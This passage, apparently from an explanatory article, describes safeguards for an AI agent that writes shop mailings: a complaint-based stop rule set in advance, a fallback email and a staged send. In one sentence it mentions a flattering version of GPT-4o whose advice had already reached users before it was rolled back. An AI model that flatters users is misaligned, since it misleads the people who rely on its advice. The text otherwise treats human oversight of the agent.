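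A stop rule switches the agent off when a measure such as complaints reaches a limit the owner set in advance. Setting it in advance matters because an owner who is pleased with this week's clicks will find reasons to continue. Suppose the shop normally gets two complaints per mailing and stops the agent at six. Chance alone would trigger the rule about once in 60 mailings, or slightly less than once a year with weekly mailings. If the true complaint rate tripled, the rule would stop the agent after the first bad mailing 55 percent of the time, and within two mailings 80 percent of the time.

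The agent also needs a safe version to fall back on, such as the last email a person wrote. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but it couldn't take back the advice the flattering version had already given. The shop can't recall an email either, but it could send the winning email to 500 people and wait a day for complaints before sending it to the rest. That would limit the damage from an email that makes people angry, though not from a false claim that nobody notices.
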